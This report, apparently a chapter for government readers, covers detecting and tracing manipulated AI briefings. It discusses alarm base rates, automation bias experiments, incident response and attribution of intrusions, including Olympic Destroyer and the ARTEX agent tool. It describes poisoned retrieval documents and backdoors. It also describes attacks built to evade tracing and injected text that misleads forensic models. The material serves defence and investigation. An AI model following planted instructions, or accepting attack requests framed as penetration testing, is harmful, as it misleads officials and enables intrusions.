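The last check is for officers to read a sample of the original reports and summarize them before looking at the assistant's version. Because random spot checks usually miss a single altered report, the sample should include the reports on every incident that could lead to a public accusation or troop movements, whether or not the briefing cites them. Officers will still miss a falsehood in the original. Hershkovitz warns that people and AI systems now rely on many of the same reference works, so an officer who looks up the bridge in a doctored Wikipedia article may confirm the assistant's mistake.

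Hershkovitz is pessimistic about detection in general. The primer reports that many detectors do little better than chance when the share of poisoned data is realistically small. The cited study tested models that write computer code, so the result may not apply to models that summarise reports. A backdoor that activates in a crisis can also look like an ordinary decline in accuracy. The ministry may therefore have to stop relying on the assistant before it can prove tampering.

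### Why most alarms are false

As with deepfake detectors, most alarms will be false if manipulation is rare. Suppose a government's offices produce 10,000 AI briefings a month, and an adversary manipulates one of them. A detector catches 95 per cent of manipulated briefings and wrongly flags 1 per cent of sound ones. In an average month it raises 0.95 correct alarms and 99.99 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is right is

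0.95 / (0.95 + 99.99) ≈ 0.009, or about 0.9 per cent.

Now suppose a second detector of the same quality examines every briefing that the first one flags. If the two make their errors independently, the second confirms 95 per cent of the correct alarms and only 1 per cent of the false ones. The chance that a confirmed alarm is right rises to

0.9025 / (0.9025 + 0.9999) ≈ 0.47, or about 47 per cent.

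| Detectors that must agree | Correct alarms a month | False alarms a month | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.95 | 100 | 0.9% |
| Two, independent | 0.90 | 1 | 47% |
| Two, where the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 0.90 | 50 | 1.8% |
| Three, independent | 0.86 | 0.01 | 99% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the detectors being independent. Two models that read the same documents will often make the same mistake, so their results will be closer to the third row than the second. A better pair would be a clean copy of the model, which reveals changes to the live one, and a telephone call to an observer near the bridge. But requiring two independent detectors to agree raises the share of manipulated briefings missed from 5 per cent to almost 10 per cent.

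The figures also depend on the adversary's motives. In the week of peace talks, the share of manipulated briefings might rise to 1 in 100. A single alarm would then be right about 49 per cent of the time, so the ministry should respond more quickly to the same alarm that week.

A single alarm should normally go to a duty analyst, who opens the original documents and runs an independent check. If the check also indicates manipulation, the analyst should alert the security officer and the minister's adviser, who hold back the disputed statement. A 47 per cent chance of manipulation is far too low to justify accusing anyone, but it is high enough to delay a speech by an hour. The minister should hear about an unconfirmed alarm only if they are about to act on the disputed statement.

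The number of false alarms also depends on the number of briefings. A central security office that receives 100 false alarms a month can't pass each one to a minister. The foreign ministry's own assistant produces one briefing a day, so the ministry would receive a false alarm about once every 100 days. It can investigate every alarm before the minister reads the briefing.

### How people respond to wrong advice

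The duty analyst may open the original documents and still believe the assistant. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) tested it on 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadet then usually received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, who had done the same task in 2022.

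In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjustment for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The two groups rejected correct advice at similar rates, 44.4 per cent for cadets and 45.1 per cent for the public. These rates are weak evidence of distrust in AI, because the study counted everyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice, and the number of rounds suggests that many of them were already right.

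The cadets' results are encouraging, but Kahn and colleagues could not establish that training caused the difference. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not test whether people notice when the AI leaves something out, and an adversary would use such an omission to hide an attack on the bridge.

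Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested. Giving more weight to a tested adviser is sensible if the label is accurate, but in the experiment the label had no connection with whether the advice was right. The same would be true of a ministry's certification if an adversary had altered the assistant since it was certified.

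The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people in which participants corrected fewer of an AI's errors if a correction took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. Research cited in *First Impressions* (2026) found that people who see an AI summary are less likely to click on the links that follow it. The ministry's software should therefore open the original report at the relevant line with one click, and marking a statement as doubtful should take no longer than approving it.

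Asking people to think harder doesn't always help. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts shown to people reviewing AI-written plans and drafts. Those asked to examine the plan's assumptions were the most accurate at judging whether it contained errors. Those asked "what if" questions did worse than people who got no prompt, although the differences were small. An analyst checking the briefing might therefore examine its assumptions, for example that the three explosions were shells.

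Errors can also spread between analysts. Pfaff (2026), who teaches at the US National Intelligence University, warns in *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* that generative models produce "convincing-but-wrong hypotheses", which analysts may repeat in their own work. The minister could then receive the same AI answer from several analysts and mistake it for several independent opinions.

### The first hours

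Suppose that at 06:40 the duty analyst finds that the briefing attributes an attack to the south when the original reports attribute it to the north, and the output from the clean copy of the model matches the analyst's reading. Brennen notes that finding the cause of an AI failure can take weeks, so every system needs a plan, written before it goes into use, for what to do with the system in the meantime. The first steps should be the same whether the cause is an attack or a fault. US guidance may eventually treat the two separately, as *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) describes plans at NIST for one set of advice on attacks against AI and another on misuse and malfunction. But at 06:40 the ministry doesn't know which set it would need.

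1. **Preserve the evidence.** An engineer copies the server's memory and disks and secures the logs before anyone restarts the machine, which would erase any weights altered only in memory. The engineer also records who handles each copy.
2. **Stop automatic actions.** A colleague cancels the agents' keys and any scheduled messages, which doesn't require switching off the server. If the assistant is causing harm at that moment, this can't wait for the copying to finish. The Japan AI Safety Institute recommends isolating the smallest faulty part and keeping the rest running, but the ministry can do that only once it knows which part is faulty.
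3. **Warn everyone who relied on the output.** The logs list who opened the briefing, including any partner governments. Staff should telephone them, because an intruder may be reading the ministry's email, and say which statements are in doubt and since when.
4. **Switch to the manual process.** Four analysts take the 40 most important sources from a printed list, starting with the sensors and partner cables. At four minutes each, they finish reading at about 07:20. The page will be late and will cover only 2 per cent of the usual items, so it should state what they left out.
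5. **Re-examine recent decisions.** If the ministry last confirmed that the system was sound nine days ago, it has nine briefings to check. With 12 claims in each and 15 minutes per claim, that is 27 hours of work. Staff should begin with claims that led to orders the minister can still reverse.
6. **Restore from a verified state.** Engineers reload signed weights and instructions, and a copy of the document store from before the first known alteration. They screen newer documents before adding them. CISA warns that intruders often leave themselves several ways back in, so engineers should look for all of them first. For the first week, analysts should keep producing the manual page and compare it with the assistant's.

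### Shutting an intruder out or watching

If the cause is an intruder, the ministry has to decide whether to remove them at once. Suppose somebody is editing stored reports with an employee's stolen password. Cancelling the password stops those edits immediately, but the intruder may have a second, undiscovered account and will now know to be more careful with it. If the ministry watches for two days instead, it may find that account and gather evidence of who is responsible, but the intruder may use that time to steal cables or delete evidence.

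CISA makes removing an intruder's access a high priority, but advises defenders to learn as much as they can first, because some intruders watch the response and change their methods. A skilled team can also move the intruder into an imitation of the document store and observe them there. The deception may not last long, because the intruder will become suspicious if their false reports never affect what the minister says.

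Watching an intruder is easier to justify when they are planting false reports than when they are stealing files. False reports do harm only if someone believes them, so further edits can't mislead officials who have switched to the manual page. But an intruder can still steal cables while being watched. The ministry should therefore shut the intruder out immediately if they can reach secret files, or if anyone still depends on the altered store. Otherwise it can watch for a fixed period, perhaps 48 hours, under a senior official who has the authority to end it sooner. Brennen advises organisations to include guidance on this choice in their incident policy, so that they don't have to start debating it during an incident.

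### Rehearsals

A written plan may fail because the printed list is out of date or because nobody on the night shift can cancel the agents' keys. CISA's 2021 playbooks call for federal agencies to test their continuity plans every year and their emergency communications every three months. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing exercises on AI. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake detector that officials are using to judge a video with grave geopolitical consequences. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise* describes two discussion exercises on AI security incidents. The second tested a draft response playbook with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

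Discussion helps people learn their roles, but the ministry also needs measurements. To find out how long detection takes, it can alter a report in a training copy of the system without telling the shift when. It should record the longest time as well as the average, because each day of delay adds another briefing to re-examine. For the manual process, it should measure how long the first page takes and how many days staff can keep going. A process that exhausts four analysts in three days is inadequate if finding the cause may take weeks.

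The hardest thing to measure is how analysts behave when the assistant's answers are plausible but wrong. Hershkovitz wants governments to run wargames on this, with decision-makers as well as analysts. The ministry could use the same method as for its cable reviewers and give each of 12 analysts ten briefings, two of them altered. Some alterations should be false statements and others should be missing incidents, which the West Point experiment couldn't cover. If the analysts catch 18 of the 24 alterations, their measured detection rate is 75 per cent, but with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 55 and 88 per cent. The ministry therefore needs several exercises before it can say whether its staff are improving. It should also count how many sound briefings the analysts reject, because analysts who rejected every briefing would catch all 24 alterations without being useful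 to the minister.

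## Tracing a manipulated answer to a document, a dataset or a change in the model

Suppose the morning briefing states that southern troops set off the explosions at the bridge, and by noon the ministry learns that they did not. The false statement may come from a document the assistant retrieved, a change to its instructions or settings, altered weights, or the supplier's training data. Investigators should test the documents first, because they are the easiest to test, and the training data last.

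They first rerun the prompt from that morning's log on a separate copy of the system. If the copy also blames the south, they can change one thing at a time to see which change makes the statement disappear. *Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a tracing method that also starts from such a log.

### Finding one document among 64

Suppose the prompt contained 64 items. The investigators run it again with only the first 32. If the assistant still blames the south, the item responsible is among those 32, and otherwise it is among the rest. They keep halving the group that contains it until one item is left. This takes six rounds, whereas removing the items one at a time could take 64 runs. As a final check, they run the prompt with only the other 63 items, and the false statement should disappear.

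If two planted articles blame the south and either is enough to mislead the model, removing only one won't change the answer. Someone who tested the 64 items by removing one at a time would therefore conclude that no document was responsible. The halving search still finds one of the two articles. The investigators can then remove it, search the remaining 63 items, and repeat until the answer changes. Running the model on both halves in each round can warn them sooner that there is more than one planted article. If the two articles are in random positions, the first split has a 51 per cent chance of separating them, in which case the answers from both halves blame the south.

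Two items may also mislead the model only in combination. One report might say that the 7th Brigade fired on the bridge, and another might wrongly list the 7th Brigade as southern. If the first split separates them, neither half alone reproduces the answer. The investigators then search the first half while keeping the second whole, which takes five rounds, and then search the second half while keeping the first whole.

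Random variation between runs can also lead the investigators to choose the wrong half. If each round points to the correct half 90 per cent of the time, all six are correct only 53 per cent of the time (0.9⁶). Running each round five times and following the majority raises this to about 95 per cent but requires 30 runs. The investigators could instead make the model always choose the likeliest next word, as Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025) did in *TracLLM* to make their results repeatable. However, if the original answer came from an unlikely choice of words, that setting may never reproduce it.

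### How accurate the tracing methods are

When either of two planted articles is enough to produce the bad answer, TracLLM divides the credit between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The software adds items to the prompt in random order and credits each one with the resulting rise in the probability of the bad answer. Whichever planted article is added first gets nearly all the credit, so each gets about half when the scores are averaged over many orders. To save time, TracLLM scores groups of items, discards the groups with low scores, and splits the others until single items remain.

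Wang and colleagues tested it on a model with 8 billion parameters. In some tests they hid five copies of an instruction in a long document. In others they planted five false texts in a database from which the system retrieved 50 texts for each question.

| Method | Planted instructions found | False texts found | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove each item in turn | 13–18% | 24–34% | 19–464 |
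| Ask the model which items it used | 16–22% | 62–74% | 1–3 |
| Give the model each item alone | 77–83% | 76–87% | 2–5 |
| TracLLM | 77–84% | 79–89% | 96–645 |

Giving the model one item at a time did almost as well as TracLLM in a small fraction of the time, because each planted text could generally mislead the model by itself. This test would miss the two reports about the 7th Brigade, so the ministry could try it first and use TracLLM if it finds nothing. Asking the model for its sources is unreliable, since a planted instruction can tell it to cite the wrong ones. *AttnTrace* (2025) uses the model's attention weights, which determine how strongly each word affects the processing of the others, and reports better results than earlier methods.

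*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, which uses a second model to identify poisoned texts. It retrieves the five texts most relevant to the question and asks the second model whether each one encourages the wrong answer. It removes those that do and retrieves replacements until it has five that don't. Against three attacks, its accuracy was between 97.4 and 99.6 per cent, and it missed at most 3.2 per cent of the poisoned texts.

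RAGForensics did much worse against attacks designed to make a system refuse to answer. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025), by some of the same researchers, found that it missed 54 to 87 per cent of the poisoned texts in four such attacks, because instructions inside the texts misled the judging model. The paper's own method, RAGOrigin, also measures how closely each text matches the question and how strongly it makes a model produce the wrong answer. RAGOrigin missed no more than 1 per cent, but that figure comes from its designers, and RAGForensics also did best in its own designers' tests. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that RAGForensics caught 85 to 99 per cent of attacks when run on smaller models.

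Chen and colleagues' own tool, TRACE, looks for influential words that recur across the retrieved documents. It raised false alarms on 13 per cent of ordinary questions and on 39 per cent when several honest documents supported the same answer, though the second figure comes from only 17 questions. This weakness matters to the ministry because, after a real attack, the sensor, the observers and the partner cables should all support the same answer.

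These methods measure a document's influence on the answer, and a true report can influence it as much as a false one. RAGForensics instructs its judging model to ignore whether the text is correct. An officer therefore has to check each suspect document against the facts before anyone calls it planted.

Sometimes only a few words of a document are false. Somebody might have changed "northern" to "southern" in a genuine cable, and deleting the whole cable would also remove its true contents. Cui and Liu's method blanks out whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, rerunning the model each time, until it finds the shortest stretch of text whose removal changes the answer. The method only requires sending the model questions, so it works even when the supplier keeps the model's weights secret.

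### Texts written to defeat tracing

An adversary can spread a false claim over several documents so that none of them is clearly to blame. Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026) tested this approach in *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*. The documents influenced answers together, while each looked less suspicious than an ordinary poisoned text. Wang and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, TracLLM finds the responsible texts if all of them are necessary or if any one is sufficient. A claim that needs any three of five documents fits neither case. The survey *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (2026) reports that tracing can also become less accurate when attackers paraphrase their texts or when honest and malicious documents support each other. *InceptionRAG* (2026) describes an attack that evades a wide range of defences, and its tests included RAGForensics.

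When no single document stands out, the investigators can remove documents in groups, such as all those that arrived within the same hour or cite the same original source.

Attackers can also target the investigators' own AI tools. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) gives the example of a file containing the words "this file has been verified irrelevant". A person would treat this as a claim to check, but a model might act on it and skip the file. Ordinary software should therefore choose which items to remove and count the results, and a person should read anything a model flags for exclusion.

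### Changed instructions, settings and weights

Zhang and colleagues suggest removing every suspect text and asking the question again. If the system gives the same wrong answer, they conclude that no attack caused it. That conclusion is too broad for the ministry, because an intruder may have altered something other than the documents.

Investigators should next compare the hashes of that morning's instructions, adapters and settings with the approved ones. Suppose a sentence in the standing instructions, a filter setting and the model version have all changed since the last sound briefing. The investigators should run the logged documents through all eight combinations of the old and new versions, because two changes may do harm only together. For example, an instruction to prefer recent sources may be harmless until a new filter removes the sensor reports.

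To test for altered weights, engineers compare the live server with a clean copy of the model, as in the routine checks. If the answer blaming the south comes only from the live server, they compare the copy they took of its memory with the signed file. They can then restore half of the altered layers at a time and rerun the prompt. In a model with 80 layers, this finds a single responsible layer in at most seven rounds.

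If the clean copy also produces the false statement, the model may have had the fault when the supplier delivered it. The logged prompt may contain a backdoor's trigger, which investigators did not have during acceptance tests. The supplier can run that prompt on copies of the model saved during training. With 32 saved copies, five tests can find the first one that gives the bad answer, if the behaviour persisted once it appeared. The supplier then mainly needs to examine the data it used between that copy and the one before.

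### Poisoned training data

In 2022 Shawn Shan and colleagues published an early method for tracing poisoned training data in neural networks. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, the method groups similar training examples, discards the groups that seem harmless, and repeats this until a suspect set remains. It transfers poorly to newer models. When Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) tested it on code-completion models in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, it missed between 17 and 89 per cent of the poisoned examples. A halving search adapted to the same task missed at least 72 per cent.

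Gao and colleagues' own method, CodeTracer, starts from one malicious output. A language model describes the unsafe behaviour, a search finds the 500 training examples most similar to the output, and the language model judges each one. Most tests had 20 poisoned examples among 80,000 clean ones, and CodeTracer missed 3 per cent or less. Tracing one output cost about $0.33. In one test it also flagged 40 clean examples, so only about a third of the examples it flagged were poisoned.

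CodeTracer needs the full set of fine-tuning data and assumes that nobody poisoned the pretraining data. It also looks for examples that resemble the bad output, so it is better suited to tracing a planted line of code than a general sympathy for the northern side. Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker could cast suspicion on an innocent contributor by submitting a fabricated report of a bad output, so they recommend that a person screen the reports first.

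A more general approach, influence estimation, asks how an answer would change if the model had never seen a particular training example. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without that example. For 100,000 examples, that means training the model 100,000 times. Researchers instead use an approximation:

influence ≈ g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(example)

Here g(example) lists how a small change to each weight would affect the model's error on that example, and g(answer) does the same for the answer under investigation. If the two lists point in similar directions, training on the example probably made the answer more likely. H is a table that corrects for how changes to different weights interact. For a model with 70 billion weights, H would have about 5 × 10²¹ entries, far too many to store, so every practical method simplifies it.

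The estimates are unreliable for several reasons. The formula assumes that training ended at a point where no small change to the weights would reduce the error, which is rarely true of large models. Retraining with the data in a different random order can also change the result. If 250 poisoned documents together caused a behaviour, removing any one of them would change almost nothing.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested the estimates by training small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern. On average, the highest-ranked examples were relevant, but many did not contain the fact or pattern itself. They also cite earlier work on models of 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases. In another study they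 cite, keyword search was better at finding documents that stated a fact. A supplier should therefore search its training data for the false claim before trying more elaborate methods.

Checking the estimates also takes a lot of computation. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, used about 5,700 GPU-hours, or about a month on eight GPUs, to check its estimates by retraining.

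One faster version, described in *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026), leaves out H and uses only the last four blocks of the model's layers. It processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs. Reddy and colleagues tested it on models that had become broadly harmful after training on insecure computer code. It ranked a random insecure example above a random secure one 86.5 per cent of the time for one model and 60.4 per cent for another, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Even at the higher rate, an average of about 127,000 clean examples would rank above each poisoned one in a set of 939,343. Such a ranking can help a developer decide what to filter out, but it is weak evidence against any particular example or the person who supplied it.

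Different attribution methods can also trace the same answer to different data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. The ministry and its supplier should agree on the methods before they see any results, and report the results of each.

### Evidence held by the supplier

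Most of the evidence about weights and training data belongs to the supplier. The supplier can also see whether the same planted text reached its other customers, which would suggest that the attacker did not specifically target the ministry. But it has a commercial reason to blame a bad document rather than its own model. Besides the audit and the old model versions that it already requires, the purchase contract should therefore give the ministry these rights:

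- **Preservation.** Within hours of a request, the supplier stops deleting relevant logs, saved copies of the model and training data. It keeps them for as long as the ministry uses the model and for some years afterwards, because a backdoor may stay dormant for a long time.
- **Replay.** Investigators can run the version that gave the answer, control its random settings and see the probabilities of different answers.
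- **Search.** The auditors can search the training data again during an investigation, with a ministry expert watching. They also examine anything that the supplier withholds from the ministry as a trade secret, and report what they find.
- **Change records.** The supplier discloses which accounts changed the data, the weights or the standing instructions during the period in question.

The supplier's cloud host and data contractors need matching obligations, or the search may end at a company that has no obligations to the ministry. The ministry also needs permission to share the evidence with its own investigators and with allied governments.

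### From a file to an account

Suppose the search leads to the cable in which someone changed "northern" to "southern". The document store's provenance record shows that the cable arrived at 03:10 with the original word and that an archivist's account changed it at 05:52 from a terminal on the second floor. The investigators can then list everything else that account edited in the past month. They may find a dozen more alterations that have not yet affected a briefing and that no test of this morning's answer could have revealed.

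Investigators can't trace a web article as far. The record gives its address and the time of collection, but whoever registered the site may have used a false name. For training data, the record may identify the dataset, the contractor who delivered it and the account that uploaded it.

Rerunning the model can show that the altered word caused the false statement, but not why somebody altered it. The archivist may have been correcting what looked like a typing error, or somebody else may have used the account. If the building's entry records show that the archivist went home at 18:00 the evening before, the investigators have to find out who was at the terminal or controlling it remotely, and who that person was working for. The document store records neither.

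## Tracing an intrusion to those responsible

Suppose an engineer finds a remote-control program on the terminal where the archivist's account was used to change the cable, and the program's connection records lead to a rented server in another country. The ministry has identified the server but doesn't know who was operating it, which organisation that person worked for, or who ordered the work.

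### From a machine to a government

In *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (2015), Thomas Rid and Ben Buchanan described attribution as a gradual reduction of uncertainty, and criticised the habit of treating it as a problem that investigators either solve or don't. In their account, technicians work out how the intruder got in, analysts work out what the operation was for, and senior officials judge who was behind it and why. The quality of the result depends on the investigators' time and resources and on the adversary's skill.

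According to *A Guide to Cyber Attribution* (2018), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US spy agencies, analysts may trace a cyber operation to a country, to a particular device or online identity, or to the person or organisation that directed it. The guide treats the last as the hardest, because analysts have to connect network activity with real people and then with those people's employers and motives.

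In the ministry's case, the investigators could identify the machine correctly and still blame the wrong government. The server may only be relaying commands from somewhere else. If the commands came from a programmer's flat, someone may have hijacked the programmer's computer. If the programmer did it, the employer may not have known, and if the employer is a contractor, any of its clients may have ordered the work. Suppose the investigators are 95 per cent sure of the machine. If they are right about that, they are 90 per cent sure of the operator, then 85 per cent sure of the organisation, and then 80 per cent sure of the sponsor. The chance that they are right about all four is

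0.95 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.58, or 58 per cent.

With good intelligence, investigators can skip some of these steps. An intercepted order from a general would identify the sponsor even if nobody learned who typed the commands.

The connection between an organisation and its sponsor can be loose. In August 2026 the US government traced a large hacking network to a private Chinese company that sold stolen information to China's intelligence services, according to Semafor's *US blames Chinese company for NASA, DOJ hacks* (2026). If a company breaks in first and looks for a buyer afterwards, perhaps nobody ordered the intrusion. Whether the state is then legally responsible is a separate question. Dakota Cary, a specialist on Chinese hacking quoted in CNN's *US says Chinese hackers hit hospitals, NASA, Senate and more* (2026), said such contractors make it harder for defenders to tell which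 intrusions belong together. An AI agent can also break in without orders from anyone.

### Kinds of evidence and how to forge them

Investigators usually combine several kinds of evidence. For example, the security company Proofpoint attributed a campaign of emails impersonating American AI experts to a Chinese group based on the campaign's malware, servers and targets, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese hackers impersonated ex-US official to steal emails from AI experts* (2026). Governments can add intercepted communications and human sources, which private companies rarely have.

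| Evidence | What it may reveal | How an adversary could forge it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Who has used this program before | Download the program, or copy parts of its code | Low |
| Infrastructure, such as servers and web addresses | Who has used these machines before | Rent or hijack a machine that another group has used | Medium |
| Habits, such as working hours, language and typical mistakes | Where and how the operators work | Imitate another group's routine | Low for a day, high for a year |
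| Targets | Who wants this information | Attack extra victims to suggest a different motive | Medium |
| Intercepted communications | Who gave the order | Stage a conversation on a line that is known to be tapped | High |
| Human sources | Who gave the order, and why | Send a false defector | High |

ODNI's guide ranks attackers' habits above the other technical clues because habits are harder to change than tools. Even careful attackers make mistakes, such as logging in once from their real IP address, and the guide advises analysts to look for them.

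An attacker's habits can still fit several countries. According to longform.social, the security company Palo Alto Networks placed one espionage group in Asia because of its language settings, its preference for tools popular in the region, its targets, and working hours that fit a time zone eight hours ahead of Greenwich. China, Taiwan, Singapore and the Philippines are all in that time zone. Claims Journal (2026) reports that some of the hackers' actions also coincided with events important to the Chinese government. That favours China, but a group that spies on dozens of governments will often be active around some event that matters to Beijing.

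An intruder's language is a poor guide to who sponsored the intrusion. Hunt.io's *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026) describes a hacker whose targets included Indonesia's foreign ministry and the archives of a Taiwanese political party, which would interest a Chinese spy agency. But the hacker's deepest intrusion was into the government of Fengtai, a district of Beijing, where the hacker took health records that a Chinese agency would have had easier ways to get.

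An investigator who traces an intrusion to a server can still blame the wrong country, because the attackers may have hijacked it. In 2019 British and American agencies reported that Turla, a Russian group, had taken over the tools and servers of Iranian hackers and used them to spy on other countries.

A claim of responsibility is also weak evidence, because hackers may take credit for attacks they had no part in. In October 2026 somebody interfered with the refrigeration in about 700 French supermarkets. Russian-aligned hackers claimed success, but France formally blamed an Iranian state-backed group. DomainTools points out that nobody has independently verified the evidence for either account.

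### The Olympic Destroyer false flag

The Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, on 9 February 2018. During the ceremony, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer disabled the Games' Wi-Fi and official website, and some spectators could not print their tickets. Technicians had most services running again by the next morning.

Within days, researchers had found signs pointing to at least three countries. Some of the file-wiping code resembled the work of Lazarus, a North Korean group. Other parts resembled tools that Chinese groups had used. The malware spread in a similar way to NotPetya, a destructive program that Western governments attributed to Russia that same month.

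The strongest evidence against North Korea was a Rich header, a little-known record that Microsoft's programming software leaves inside a program, listing the tools that built it. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched the one in an earlier Lazarus program. Researchers at the Russian security company Kaspersky then compared the header with the rest of the file. The header listed programming tools from the 1990s, but the code referred to a Microsoft component that did not exist when those tools came out. Somebody had copied the header from the Lazarus program into Olympic Destroyer. An ordinary programmer has no reason to do this, so the copied header was evidence that somebody wanted to frame North Korea.

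Finding the forgery didn't show who had made it. Michael Matonis, then at the security company FireEye, made progress by setting the malware aside and studying the infected documents the attackers had sent out before the Games. They led him to a network of servers and web addresses, one of which the FBI had connected with attacks on American election boards in 2016. US authorities had attributed those attacks to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Russia also had a motive, because the Olympic authorities had barred its team from competing under the Russian flag over doping.

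By the end of February, US officials had told the *Washington Post* that the GRU was responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean. In October 2020, 32 months after the ceremony, the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over this and other attacks. Russia denied involvement. Although the forgers controlled everything inside the malware, they could not change what their own servers had done two years earlier.

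### Likelihood and confidence

Investigators report their confidence separately from the likelihood that a particular state was responsible. Confidence should be lower when a new discovery could easily change the answer.

A 2015 directive on US intelligence analysis assigns fixed ranges to words of likelihood, such as 55 to 80 per cent for "likely" and 80 to 95 per cent for "very likely". It also tells analysts not to combine a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence, so that readers don't confuse them. ODNI's attribution guide separates the two less clearly, because its confidence levels partly measure likelihood. High confidence is reserved for judgments that are beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial support for the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half of the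 evidence points one way but important information is missing. Readers who see "high confidence" in an American attribution should therefore check which meaning the author intended.

Agencies with access to the same reporting can also differ in how confident they are in a conclusion. In January 2017 the CIA and the FBI had high confidence that Russia had tried to help Donald Trump win the 2016 election, while the NSA had only moderate confidence.

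Suppose the ministry's investigators initially think there is a 40 per cent chance that state A, the northern side in the ceasefire, ordered the change to the cable. The north gained from the change because the altered cable blamed the south. The other 60 per cent covers criminals, a disgruntled employee, other states, and the south, which might have planted a crude forgery so that the ministry would find it and blame the north.

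The investigators learn that the intruder used a widely shared hacking tool. They estimate that the north's hackers use it in 50 per cent of their intrusions and that the other suspects use it in 40 per cent. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 divided by 0.4, or 1.25. The starting odds that the north was responsible are 40 to 60, or about 0.67. Multiplying by 1.25 gives odds of about 0.83, so the evidence raises the probability only slightly, from 40 per cent to about 45 per cent.

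They then learn that the north's intelligence service used the same server last year. They estimate a 60 per cent chance of finding such a connection if the north was responsible. They put the chance at 10 per cent if somebody else was, because hosting companies rent the same machine to one customer after another. The first figure is six times the second, so the odds that the north was responsible rise to 5 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent.

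But a competent adversary who wanted to frame the north would choose a server with this history. If that possibility raises the 10 per cent to 20, the ratio falls to 3 and the final probability to about 71 per cent. This one assumption, which nobody can check, lowers the judgment from "very likely" to "likely" in the American vocabulary.

The starting figure of 40 per cent is a guess too, so the investigators should see what happens if they change it.

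| Starting estimate | After the shared tool | After the server, few false flags | After the server, more false flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 65% | 48% |
| 40% | 45% | 83% | 71% |
| 60% | 65% | 92% | 85% |

Three sensible analysts could look at the same evidence and put the probability that the north is guilty anywhere between 48 and 92 per cent, which is a good reason to report low confidence. An allied government might then supply a recording of northern officers discussing the cable before the ministry has told anyone about it. If such a recording is 30 times as likely to be found when the north is guilty as when it is not, the range narrows to between 97 and 99.7 per cent. The analysts can then report high confidence even if they disagree on the starting figure.

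Multiplying the ratios is valid only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If somebody rented the north's old server to frame the north, they would probably also choose a tool the north uses. The investigators would then be counting one deception as two pieces of evidence.

### ARTEX

The shared tool in the ministry's case could be ARTEX, which many attackers used in the second half of 2026. It is a program for penetration testing, in which a security team breaks into a system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. A developer called Autumn-27 published it for free in July. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*, reports that the *Wall Street Journal* identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. In October the developer withdrew the program, acknowledging that criminals had abused it but denying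 responsibility for their crimes.

According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), issued on 13 November, an ARTEX user types a goal in ordinary language, and a group of AI agents turns it into commands, runs them and decides what to try next. (The bureau's notices use the government's new term for AI, "super intelligence", or SI.) ARTEX has no model of its own and sends its requests to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT, Grok, Kimi or DeepSeek. The copies that attackers controlled most often used Chinese models, especially the cheaper DeepSeek versions, which accepted requests that the user described as penetration testing.

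Some intruders went from choosing a target to having administrator access in under three hours. Their tool may set off many alarms, but the attack can be over before defenders have organised a response. In *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems*, Constantin (2026) reports that Joe Lin, who runs a company that develops hacking tools for the US government, described the trade-off as speed in exchange for stealth and depth.

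Withdrawing the original did little, because copies, modified versions and a commercial edition were already circulating. By early November researchers had counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, and the FBI thinks the true number of installations is much higher. The users have little in common. Some, seeking money, stole the personal information of about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. Others broke into a backup service run by the software company ConnectWise and gained access to more than 2,250 of its customers' systems. Microsoft attributed that attack to Chinese state-backed hackers.

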